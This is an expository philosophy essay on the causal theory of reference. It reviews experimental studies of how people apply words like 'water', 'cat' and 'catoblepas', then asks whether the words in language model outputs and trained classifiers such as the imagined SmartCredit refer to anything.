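Thomasson and Reinikainen disagree about what we would say if a new race of sparrows turned out to be robots. Much of the case for the causal theory relies on similar claims about what people would say, which philosophers have usually made without asking ordinary speakers. Psychologists were asking them in the 1980s, and philosophers took up the method in earnest after 2004, when Edouard Machery and three colleagues tested Kripke's judgements about proper names. Slezak reports in *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year-Olds* that Machery's team found Westerners tended to agree with Kripke, while Chinese participants tended to agree with the description theory.

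### What people call water

One psychological theory holds that people call a liquid "water" if they believe it contains H2O, or enough of it. Malt tested this theory in four experiments with 159 undergraduates in all, reported in *Water Is Not H2O* (1994). She asked students to estimate the percentage of H2O in liquids that people call water and in liquids they don't. The students put tea at 91 per cent and salt water at 83 per cent, as Tobia, Newman and Knobe note in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020). Their beliefs about composition therefore can't explain why people call salt water "water" but not tea. Malt's other results suggested that a liquid's use, location and source matter too.

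On the causal theory, "water" can be true of a liquid whatever speakers believe is in it, so this isn't direct evidence against the theory. But it is awkward for anyone who says that the word applies to whatever is mostly H2O. The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea *is* water, and that we don't call it water because we have a more informative word for it. Similarly, people seldom call their dog an animal, although it is one.

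Malt's results may have reflected her students' limited knowledge of chemistry. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated her tasks with Italian chemists and laypeople. In the first comparison, groups of 22 or 23 people each rated 47 liquids. Laypeople's estimates averaged 69 per cent H2O for the waters and 51 per cent for the other liquids, while the chemists' averaged 96 and 68. Even the chemists' estimates for the two categories overlapped, with one of the waters at 85 per cent and one of the other liquids at 96.

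Mazzuca and colleagues also asked how typical each kind of water was. In both groups, the answers closely followed other people's ratings of how central that water is to human life. Adding the estimates of H2O improved the prediction only for the chemists, and only raised the share of variation explained from 65 to 67 per cent. However, typicality is a poor guide to what a word applies to, since a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin but both are birds.

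Such tasks may also measure which labels people have heard. When the researchers asked 17 Italians for unusual types of water, four named white spirit, presumably because its Italian name, *acquaragia*, contains the word for water.

### Cats that turn out to be robots

Early experiments by the psychologists Frank Keil and Lance Rips seemed to support Kripke and Putnam. Keil asked whether a horse painted with stripes was a horse or a zebra. But these experiments concerned individual animals, whereas Putnam's story about robot cats concerns a whole kind. In *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) tested both types of story on students in London, 28 in the first experiment and 37 in the second.

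In one story, you have a pet cat named Tibby, and scientists discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. You examine Tibby and find that she is a robot too. The students marked sentences about the story as true or false, and did the same for similar stories about water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. On the causal theory, cats exist in this story and Tibby is one. The results for all seven words together were:

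| Pair of sentences | Answers that fit the causal theory (first, second experiment) | Same answer to both sentences (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats do exist" and "Cats do not exist" | 88%, 87% | 4%, 7% |
| Tibby is a cat, although people wrongly took her for a mammal; Tibby isn't a cat, although she is a Martian-controlled robot (both paraphrased) | 58%, 76% | 31%, 15% |

Braisby and colleagues concluded that a word such as "cat" has different senses in different contexts. In one of the sentences about Tibby it may stand for the things we have always called cats, and in the other for a type of mammal, so a student could accept both without contradicting herself.

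The first row of the table supports Kripke and Putnam quite strongly. Braisby and colleagues reply that the students' only reason for agreeing that cats exist may have been that the things in the story exist, and that the students may not have thought those things still belonged to the same natural kind. Even if so, the students were applying the word to its samples rather than to whatever fits the description "mammal", which is most of what Putnam's account requires.

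The second row may partly reflect the wording. Each sentence about Tibby ends with a clause that is true in the story, and some students may have marked the whole sentence as true because of it. There is also little sign that the students were knowingly using two senses. In the second experiment, 27 of the 37 students said that nobody could give the same answer to both sentences without contradiction, but this opinion made no difference to how often they did so themselves.

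Responses to a story in which only Tibby is a robot were harder to reconcile with the causal theory. The theory implies that Tibby is not a cat if ordinary cats are mammals and she isn't. Yet the students agreed about half the time that such an individual still belonged to the kind.

### One meaning or two

If people sometimes go by appearance and sometimes by underlying nature, kind words may have two meanings. On this ambiguity theory, "water" in one sense applies to whatever fits the familiar description, and in the other to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) defended the theory in *Ambiguous Reference*, drawing on Kitcher's idea that different uses of a term can refer in different ways. Their experiments used a story in which reports of a fabulous animal, known by the medieval name "catoblepas", went back to sightings of wildebeest.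 Participants' answers depended on the context, and some participants seemed to contradict themselves.

One would expect speakers to notice if a word had two meanings. Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja tested this in 2009 by letting people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" when asked whether something belonged to a kind. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) reports that only 17 per cent chose that answer. This counts against the ambiguity theory, but not heavily, because people can overlook closely related meanings. For example, "book" can mean a bound copy or the work printed in it, and few readers stop to distinguish the two.

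In 2012, James Genone and Tania Lombrozo found that most of their participants used both descriptive and causal information in judging what a word referred to. The researchers took this to favour a hybrid theory, in which a natural-kind word has one meaning that depends on both. Descriptions have a larger role in this theory than in Devitt and Sterelny's hybrid theory, since they can include a kind's familiar appearance. But the word Genone and Lombrozo tested, "tyleritis", was invented, as was "zircaum" in the 2009 experiment. People who have just met a word may use everything the story tells them about it, even if they treat familiar words differently.

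Tobia and colleagues used familiar words. They gave 600 people recruited online a Twin Earth story about water, gold or tigers, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. In the main version, the stuff or animal looked just like the familiar kind but had a different underlying nature. Participants could say that it belonged to the kind, that it didn't, or that it did in one sense but, "if you think about what it really means", not in another. Other participants read a version in which it looked different too:

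| Word | Belongs | Doesn't belong | Belongs in one sense but not in another | Same mixed answer when it also looked different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% | 19% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% | 25% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% | 15% |

For all three words, the mixed answer was the most popular when appearances matched, and only a minority gave Putnam's answer. Tobia and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that kind words have two senses. But neither sense applies to something with neither the appearance nor the nature of water, so the mixed answers in the last column suggest that some people chose that answer for other reasons.

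Another 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately, from 1 for disagreement to 7 for agreement. When appearances matched, the average was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it isn't truly one at all", both only a little above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues admit that people may have been trying to say that the thing belonged to the kind to an intermediate degree, as someone might say that a man of five feet eleven is tall to some degree. They suggest testing this by asking people whether such a man is tall in one sense but not in another.

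They also tested the effect of context. In an experiment with 456 people, some read that a university had to provide water for a science test, and others read that a town banned unapproved pools of water. Those who read about the town's ban were more willing to call the liquid from Twin Earth "water". A more realistic story was about salmon that a laboratory had genetically modified to grow all year round. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly at four elite American universities, were more willing to call the fish salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about laboratory testing. Context accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the online group's answers and 6.5 per cent in the students'.

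The ambiguity theory can explain these shifts, but so can the purpose of the rules. A town that bans unapproved pools presumably doesn't care what the liquid is made of. Participants may have been judging what the rule ought to cover, as a court might, without giving "water" a second meaning.

*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a later experiment whose results did not match the ambiguity theory's predictions. In it, 600 people read online about newly discovered samples that looked like a familiar kind but differed in their deep structure. The experimenters used three sets of questions, and the answers were consistent with the view that underlying nature alone decides what belongs to a kind. Since the stories resemble those that Tobia and colleagues used, the wording of the questions may explain much of the difference in results.

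### Water that looks like a green stone

In a 2021 study, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä also reversed the Twin Earth story, keeping the underlying nature and changing the appearance. On one imaginary planet, H2O is greenish and stays solid up to about 800 °C. The researchers tested five kind words, including "tiger", by asking people whether sentences were true and by having them produce their own sentences.

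Devitt and Porter's ordinary Twin Earth stories strongly supported Kripke and Putnam, since sharing a kind's familiar appearance was not enough to make something a member. But in the reversed stories, sharing the kind's underlying nature did not seem to be enough either. In a third experiment, people's willingness to count something as a member of a kind rose gradually with its similarity to the standard samples. Devitt and Porter think this gradual rise may favour the hybrid theory, since neither the causal theory nor the ambiguity theory explains it well.

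They don't accept that the reversed stories show that appearance matters. A substance's nature causes its visible features, so a green mineral that behaves so differently from water probably has a different nature, even if its formula is also H2O. This is a reasonable defence of Kripke and Putnam, but the experiment doesn't show whether the participants reasoned this way.

A simpler explanation for "water" is that people don't usually call solid H2O "water" on Earth either. When Mazzuca and colleagues asked 15 Italians for things that are similar to water but people don't call "water", five said ice. This explanation doesn't apply to tigers. For animals, Devitt and Porter suggest a better story, in which an ordinary cause in the environment explains why a creature with a tiger's nature looks unfamiliar.

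### Opinions about reference and ordinary use

An experimenter can ask people what a word refers to, ask them whether a sentence containing it is true, or have them write sentences with it. Genoveva Martí and Michael Devitt object to the first method. They argue that being able to use a word doesn't give a speaker reliable opinions about what it refers to, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Small changes in the wording of questions about reference have also produced large changes in the answers.

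Devitt has argued that if we rely on opinions about reference, philosophers' opinions are better than ordinary speakers', just as physicists' opinions about physics are better than other people's. Slezak replies that professional training is also effective at spreading shared mistakes. He compares Kripke's judgements to an optical illusion, which can seem convincing to everyone who sees it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we can measure the lines in an optical illusion, but it is unclear what would count as measuring reference.

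Devitt's preferred answer is to study what people say. He and Nicolas Porot argued in 2018 that asking whether a sentence is true does test use, though imperfectly. Someone who calls "Cats exist" true is saying that cats exist, but the experimenter has supplied the words. Martí thinks this method raises much the same worries as asking about reference. Devitt and Porot therefore recommended *elicited production*, in which people read a story and then write about it in their own words. Kripke had already made a prediction of this kind when he claimed that the newspapers would announce that gold was blue.

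### What textbooks should say about the catoblepas

Devitt and Porter used elicited production to test a kind word and expected the results to support the causal theory. They rewrote Nichols and colleagues' story about the catoblepas. In the story, biologists in the Middle Ages describe a bull-like animal with scales, poisonous breath and a head so heavy that it always hangs down. Historians later discover that the biologists had been watching wildebeest and had mistaken their rough manes for scales. The story mentions the name "catoblepas" but never uses it to talk about the animals, to avoid suggesting that catoblepas existed.

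Eighty people read this online and wrote what, if anything, textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Thirty gave answers that fitted the causal theory, such as that catoblepas are wildebeest, and 23 gave answers that fitted the description theory, such as that catoblepas never existed. Devitt and Porter discarded the other 27 answers as irrelevant or unclear, including one person's answer that the animals were really wildebeest and that there is therefore no such thing as a catoblepas.

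They then gave the same story to other people and asked whether two sentences were true:

| What people saw | Agreed that catoblepas were real animals, falsely described | Agreed that catoblepas did not really exist |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first sentence (38 people) | 89% | – |
| Only the second sentence (40 people) | – | 82.5% |
| The first, then the second (31 people) | 90% | 48% |
| The second, then the first (31 people) | 77% | 77% |
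| Both together, with a free choice (40 people) | 60% | 45% |

Half of the 62 people who judged the sentences one after the other gave the same answer to both. A general tendency to agree with whatever one reads can't explain all of these matching answers, since it usually adds only about 10 percentage points to the rate of agreement. This tendency also had little visible effect when Devitt and Porot tested proper names. There, 95 per cent of participants gave the causal theory's answer for one name and 81 per cent for another, even though the sentence they read fitted the description theory.

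Devitt and Porter suspect that the test was faulty. The participants had never encountered the word "catoblepas", so it had no established meaning in their language, and they had to guess what the experimenters meant by it. The same objection applies to "zircaum" and "tyleritis". But a causal theorist can't rely on this objection too heavily, because on her theory hearing a word once can be enough to borrow its reference. Devitt and Porter recognize this, but reply that people needn't borrow a word's reference whenever they can. They still accept that the results are evidence against the causal theory.

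Some of the apparent contradictions may not be real. One participant who had accepted both sentences explained that the creature *as described* did not exist, but that it was a real animal that people had described inaccurately. This is consistent, and a causal theorist could agree with it. If others also took "did not really exist" to mean that nothing was like the description, the second sentence doesn't test what it was supposed to test. Other explanations are harder to read as consistent, such as one that the name described a real animal, "just a different one".

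### Telling the explanations apart

Nichols and colleagues' ambiguity theory easily explains why answers change with the context. Its weakness is that ordinary life seldom requires speakers to choose between the two meanings. "There is water in the Hoover Dam" is true on both, and Nichols and colleagues think it does no harm if nothing determines which one the speaker intends. Devitt and Porter reply that this is harmless only if it is rare. If speakers hardly ever intend one meaning and not the other, there is little reason to say that the word has two meanings.

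The hybrid theory gives the word only one meaning, so its defenders have to explain why people use it differently in different contexts. They can say that when appearance and underlying nature conflict, there is no fact about whether the word applies, and people decide as seems best at the time. Neither theory easily explains why people were so confident. Those who saw both sentences about the catoblepas together split almost evenly, but rated their confidence at 8.1 out of 10 on average.

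Devitt and Porter conclude that different words refer in different ways. Biologists use "echidna" for animals with a certain ancestry or genetic nature, whatever they look like, so a description of their appearance can't determine what the word refers to. "Predator" describes what an animal does. Laypeople who talk about molybdenum probably borrow the word from scientists, but they have their own uses for water and salmon, and a description may partly determine what those words refer to. Devitt, a long-standing defender of the causal theory, now thinks that laypeople borrow the reference of biological words from scientists much less often than the theory implies.

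This is plausible, but the experiments have hardly tested it. The seven kind words in Braisby and colleagues' second experiment gave much the same results as one another, and so did the words for gold, tigers and water in most of Tobia and colleagues' tests. None of these words is much like "predator" or "molybdenum".

In a ten-country study by Machery and others, described by Mazzuca and colleagues, Indian and Indonesian participants gave the answer that favours an underlying nature more often than Americans did when an explosion made lemons resemble oranges. They gave it less often than Americans when a newly discovered liquid seemed exactly like water but had a different chemical structure. This may reflect a difference between the words, but one story is about a change and the other about a discovery, which could explain the results equally well. Better-educated participants also went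 by underlying nature more often, especially for water, perhaps because they had learned its formula at school.

To separate the three explanations, Devitt and Porter recommend testing many familiar words in realistic stories. Each theory makes different predictions about such a test:

- If "salmon" is ambiguous, someone who calls the modified fish salmon at the market but not in the laboratory should see no conflict between her answers once she is asked about both. She should also recognize the two meanings in her everyday speech.
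- If "salmon" has one hybrid meaning, she should become gradually less willing to use the word as the fish's genes or appearance differ more from those of ordinary salmon, and she should be unsure when the two conflict.
- If different words work by different rules, "molybdenum" should follow underlying nature in every setting and "predator" should follow behaviour, while words such as "salmon" may give mixed results.

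If a speaker answered differently in the market and in the laboratory, that alone would not show that the word is ambiguous. Tobia and colleagues point out that "healthy" may have a single meaning in which the weight of sugar and vitamins varies with context, so that orange juice counts as healthy in one conversation and not in another. The weight of genes and appearance could vary in the same way for "salmon". The experimenter would also need to find out whether the speaker thinks she used the word in two senses or changed her mind.

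## Whether the words of language models refer

Everyone who took part in these experiments had drunk water, and many had probably eaten salmon, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has done neither. Developers train it to predict how passages continue, using an enormous amount of text, and it can then produce new text. If it produces the sentence "Elms are trees", does its word "elm" stand for elms? Philosophers have turned to the causal theory because, under that theory, a person who borrows a word from others needs very little to refer with it.

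### The argument from form

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (strings of symbols and their patterns) can't learn meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the story they used to illustrate this. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. It has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, so its messages seem to mean nothing, even if the castaways understand them as English.

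Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But a plausible answer doesn't show that the words in it refer to anything, and a sceptic can still argue as follows:

1. A model trained only on text receives nothing but strings of symbols.
2. The way symbols are arranged doesn't determine what they stand for.
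3. So nothing connects the words that the model produces with things in the world.

Putnam's permutation argument supports premise 2.

### Text with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen reject premise 1. They argue that the training text consists of strings that people have already used to refer to things, and that the strings have this history whether or not the model has any access to it.

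In their main example, Luke has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. He has written something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about the man is true of Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, the trail wouldn't refer to anyone. Luke's word differs from the trail because other people's use of the word leads back to Peano.

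Now suppose that developers train a model on the same article and it produces the same false sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen's reasoning then runs:

1. The people from whom the article's writer got the name used it to refer to Peano.
2. The model's word comes from the article, so its history leads back to Peano, as Luke's does.
3. Luke's ignorance doesn't stop his word from referring, so a model's ignorance needn't either.
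4. Therefore, if the model continues the community's use of the name in the way that Luke does, its word refers to Peano.

They don't claim to have shown that the model continues that use, but they think it is some evidence that chatbots seem to take part in conversations in ordinary ways. They also leave aside whether the model *itself* refers to Peano, and ask only whether its words do.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with only a text screen to connect him to the world. He gradually learns to send messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably accept that he refers to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a speaker must have had contact with the world beyond text. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so he may have something else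 that a model lacks.

### Borrowing without an intention

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a speaker may need a "thin" version of the intention that Kripke required of people who borrow a word's reference from others, which a small child can have without thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether a language model can have this thin intention, and warn against expecting more of models than of children.

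Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't have such intentions. They start from ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. They then extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something in the speaker must connect it with the conventions of one of them. This can be as simple as Sita's concept of the animal leading her to use the word.

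A language model breaks text into pieces called tokens and represents each token by a list of numbers, or vector. Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against models is that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant. That is true of the vector a model starts with, but later processing adjusts it to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of an earlier model, BERT, in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. They also note that context usually shows whether "kiwi" stands for the fruit or the bird. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are still right that a sentence about a bat with no context would be ambiguous if a model produced it but not if Sita said it.

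Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from training is better. Developers train a model to predict tokens, so if the model has any implicit intention, it is presumably to predict the next token. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and they see nothing in the network that represents its data as language.

Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to keep a name's reference distinguishes someone who continues an established use of "Napoleon" from someone who gives the name to an aardvark. One possible reply is that training does something similar, because a model that regularly put "Napoleon" where people write "aardvark" would predict its training text badly, and training would correct it. Patrick Butlin proposed a related test in 2021. As Søgaard describes it in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), a system defers to experts if it is disposed to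 stop applying a concept to certain things when it learns that experts don't. Søgaard thinks language models pass this test.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that this is only conformity to patterns of words. They imagine a community whose language has the syntax of English but very different meanings. If its members happened to produce the same text as we do, a model trained on their text would be identical to one trained on ours. They use this case against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's words get their meaning from the training text, somewhat as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. The case would be a poor objection to the causal theory, because Putnam's two Oscars are also alike inside and their words still refer to different liquids. But the Oscars' words had to get their reference somehow, and on Kripke's account, speakers who borrow a word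 get its reference partly through an intention. It is hard to say whether reliable conformity could replace that intention, because Kripke never explained what having it consists in.

If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. Baggio and Murphy point out a problem with this in *On the referential capacity of language models*. Suppose a model writes a biography containing the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna". If "Peano" refers to nobody in that sentence, the sentence is false only under a reader's interpretation, and it becomes harder to hold the text to any public standard. The problem may be small, though, because readers who all interpret the sentence as English will agree that it is false.

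### Which words, and which links

Baggio and Murphy accept that the externalist argument works for a narrow class of words, such as proper names, but object to extending it to the rest of the language. They doubt that the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to any thing or event, rather than to people's concepts. Words like "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a language model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. This is a fair limit on the argument, but it doesn't affect natural-kind words like "elm" and "gold", and it applies to human speakers too, since few causal theorists think that people grounded "democracy" in samples.

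Another objection is that tokens are often not words. One widely used system splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and it is hard to see what the history of "lessness" could be. But a telegraph breaks words into dots and dashes, and people can still use it to pass on a name, because the receiver puts the pieces back together.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (revised 2025) have a different worry, that a causal connection isn't enough for reference. They agree that text connects models with the world through the people who wrote it. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium either, and their words for it still refer. But causal connections are everywhere, and smoke doesn't refer to the fire that causes it. A representation can also be wrong, so Coelho Mollo and Millière require an internal state that has the function of carrying information about something, as in teleological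 theories of content.

The immediate function of a language model is to predict tokens, which involves only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can add functions that involve the world. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer factually accurate answers, the adjustments favour internal states that track the facts, and those states acquire the function of tracking them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text may be enough to produce such functions in some limited domains.

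A worry about whether content is determinate arises here, though Coelho Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries of this kind as misguided. Judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. A state that tracks the facts and one that tracks the judges' beliefs lead to the same answers when the judges are right, but when the judges are wrong, the adjustments made in training favour the state that tracks their beliefs. So it isn't clear that the state selected by training has the function of tracking the facts.

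Søgaard objects to the view that only models tuned by human feedback can refer. He imagines a model that already does so well that the tuning changes nothing. The tuned and untuned versions are then identical in every number, yet only one of them refers, and so do its copies but not the other's. He finds this absurd. An externalist who accepts Putnam's verdict on the Oscars should find it less so. (The objection also applies less clearly to Coelho Mollo and Millière's revised view, which allows some reference without tuning.)

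He also objects that relying on causal chains alone makes understanding too easy. A program that had learned nothing from its training text except that full stops often come before capital letters would still have the right causal connection with the text. This is a strong objection to anyone who says that such a program *understands* English. Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is only about reference, and Luke can refer with very little understanding.

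Søgaard explains reference through both communicative chains and a model's internal structure. Researchers have found that the vectors for words in different languages form patterns similar enough to extract a bilingual dictionary from them without any translations to start from. He suggests that such structure may fix what colour words refer to, while names depend more on the chains.

### Water and oxygen

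Even if a model can borrow a word, the word's history may not determine what it refers to. Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, that explaining why "water" refers to one thing *rather than* another requires citing a difference between them. The word's history explains why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because H2O played a part in that history and XYZ didn't. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because people in contact with H2O were always in contact with oxygen too.

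Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could determine what "water" refers to, since chemists use the word for pure H2O and not for pure oxygen. But they don't always use it in the same way. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one studying the effects of isotopes may not. We would have to say which of the chemists' uses everyone else defers to, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can do this without appealing to the beliefs and abilities that were supposed to be unnecessary.

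This is the version of the qua problem about why "Nana" names a whole cat and not its head, since a glass of water contains oxygen but isn't a sample of it. Ostertag is right that a causal trail alone doesn't solve it. But the problem is about how people grounded "water", and it gives no special reason to doubt that the word refers when a model uses it. Whatever solved the problem for the first speakers, perhaps a description such as "this liquid", is part of the history that later speakers inherit. People who borrow the word don't have to solve the problem again, so if models can borrow at all, they don't have to either.

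### The output "high risk"

Some systems can't rely on borrowing in this way, because their outputs get whatever reference they have from their own training. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) discusses an imaginary system called SmartCredit. Lucie applies for a mortgage, SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550 and classes her as high risk, and the bank turns her down without anyone looking at her application. She wants to know what makes the output an assessment of *her creditworthiness*.

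SmartCredit began as a general neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its developers gave it past borrowers' records that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and repeatedly adjusted the weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. With different labels, the same network could have ended up predicting people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the answer to Lucie's question lies in this history, not in the calculations inside the program.

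Kripke's account doesn't apply directly. SmartCredit never points at anything, and it has no intention of using "high risk" as its developers do. Cappelen and Dever think that pointing and intending may be just the human way of doing something more general, which training can also do. On their proposal, SmartCredit's output stands for being high risk because the scoring rewarded it for matching labels that people had assigned for being high risk. We can compare the two cases part by part:

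| Part of the theory | Naming gold | Training SmartCredit |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | The yellow nuggets | Records labelled "high risk" |
| Foils | Pyrites, brass | Records labelled "low risk" |
| What ties the word to the samples | The namer's intention to name their kind | Adjustments that reward matching the labels |
| New cases | Gold still underground | Lucie |

### What the labelled examples have in common

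A set of labelled records fits many categories, just as one animal is an echidna, a monotreme and a mammal. Suppose a programmer goes through a bank's old files and labels everyone who defaulted as high risk and everyone who repaid as low risk. The people in the first group have all defaulted, but that isn't the same as being high risk, since a careful borrower may default after falling ill and a reckless one may repay through luck. If the labels came from the bank's old assessors instead, the people labelled high risk would also have in common that an assessor thought they were risky.

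Cappelen and Dever add two complications. Pat might mistakenly label three people who repaid, A, B and C, as "high risk". The records labelled "high risk" then fit the category *high risk or one of A, B and C* better than they fit *high risk*. Or Pat might invent extra borrowers to enlarge the collection. There is no fact about whether an invented borrower would have defaulted, so these records have in common only that Pat thinks of them as risky.

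They consider two rules for choosing the category. Under the first, the output stands for the property that all the records with a given label actually share. This makes the labeller's mistakes part of what the output means, though one could require only that *most* of the records share the property, as Kripke did to allow for fool's gold among the samples of gold. That would deal with A, B and C, but it wouldn't distinguish being high risk from having defaulted. Under the second rule, the output stands for the property the labeller intended to mark. This gives the answer the bank wants, but only because Pat could already think about risk. SmartCredit would then get its reference from Pat's thoughts, much as someone who borrows a word gets its reference from her source, and the training wouldn't have selected the category by itself.

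What the program's output refers to can also depend on how developers score errors. Suppose the program gives someone labelled high risk only a 1 per cent probability of being high risk. Lowering this to 0.1 per cent raises the penalty by less than 2 per cent on the Brier score, a common measure of error, but by 50 per cent on log loss, another common measure. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit makes extreme errors about people who speculate in bitcoin. If its output stands for the simplest category that it gets right on the chosen measure, it might stand for *high risk* on the Brier score, but for *a bitcoin speculator, or anyone else who is high risk* on log loss.

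The example works only if the program's errors are all in the same direction. The odd category includes every speculator, so it fits better when the program wrongly rates safe speculators as risky. A speculator whom the program confidently rates as safe is evidence against the odd category, whether or not the rating is correct.

To choose between such interpretations, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson and prefer the account of reference that gives *us*, the interpreters, the most knowledge. The choice may then depend on how many speculators apply for loans and whether the bank would lend to them anyway. This is a sensible way for a bank to decide how to read the output, but it is less plausible as an account of what the output already stood for, since the bank could change what it stood for by changing its lending policy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also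 recommend the most informative interpretation, but they see no reason to conclude that the output really has that meaning.

Appeals to explanatory and natural properties help with "cat" and "gold", but they don't help much with "high risk". People default because of illness, divorce, gambling and bad luck, so there is probably no underlying nature for "high risk" to name. Such appeals help more with a label such as "duck".

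### When a trained system changes

Cappelen and Dever also ask what preserves reference after training. If someone trains a program in Oslo to recognize ducks and emails a copy to Austin, the copy's outputs are presumably about ducks as well. The case is less clear if programmers take a program that recognizes Pacific black ducks and recalculate its weights from a description of an eider's colouring, without showing it any eiders. If its new output refers to eiders, the description seems largely responsible for that reference.

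Their most interesting case is a program that learns to detect cancer from labelled examples and then goes on adjusting its own categories. It might come to disagree with its original labels in three ways:

- It detects cancer better than the doctors who labelled the examples, and corrects their mistakes.
- It finds that "cancer" lumps together different conditions, and tracks a medically better category.
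- It drifts until it tracks some pattern in the blood that interests nobody.

The causal theory predicts the first outcome if most of the labels were right, because some samples can turn out to lack the underlying nature the others share, and so never to have belonged. The second resembles the discovery that jade is two minerals, after which people could have kept the word or dropped it. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that future speakers will settle them by deciding how to interpret these systems. The third looks like a change of reference, but it could also be a long series of mistakes about cancer. We would need to add something like Devitt's count of groundings to the theory to determine when such mistakes become a change of reference.

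### Images and tools

Many models now learn from pictures as well as text, so premise 1 of the argument from form isn't true of them. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither processing images nor having a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. Connecting the word "dog" with a stored image only connects one representation with another, and something still has to connect the image with dogs. Photographs also reach a model through people, who chose what to photograph.

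Images may still change which part of the causal theory applies. A captioned photograph of a tiger is a labelled example, so a model trained on many of them is somewhat like a person who has seen samples rather than only borrowed the word. It might learn to tell elms from beeches, which Putnam couldn't do, though no photograph could distinguish water from XYZ. The qua problem also arises for photographs, so the model needs captioned photographs of lions and zebras as foils.

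Tools make a larger difference, because a program that acts can make mistakes that don't depend on anyone's labels. Suppose a program controls laboratory equipment, orders a sample of gold and tests it. If the supplier sends pyrite, the test will fail, and the program can send the sample back. Reference would then help explain what the program does, as Devitt said it does for people. Its word "gold" is connected with gold by the orders it places and the samples it rejects, as well as by the text it learned from. A program that looks up what chemists have written and corrects its use of the word to match also comes closer to meeting Butlin's test of deference, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that it *intends* to defer.

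Suppose such a program has a camera and a robotic arm, keeps finding a kind of beetle that nobody has named, and starts to label it "zib". The program has no earlier use to borrow, so it is in the same position as Adam when he named the elephant. If it only sorts beetles by their appearance, "zib" may stand for anything that looks like the beetle. If it also dissects them, compares their genes and withdraws the label from a lookalike, there is more reason to say that it has named a species. Putnam gave much the same reason for thinking that Archimedes had named gold.
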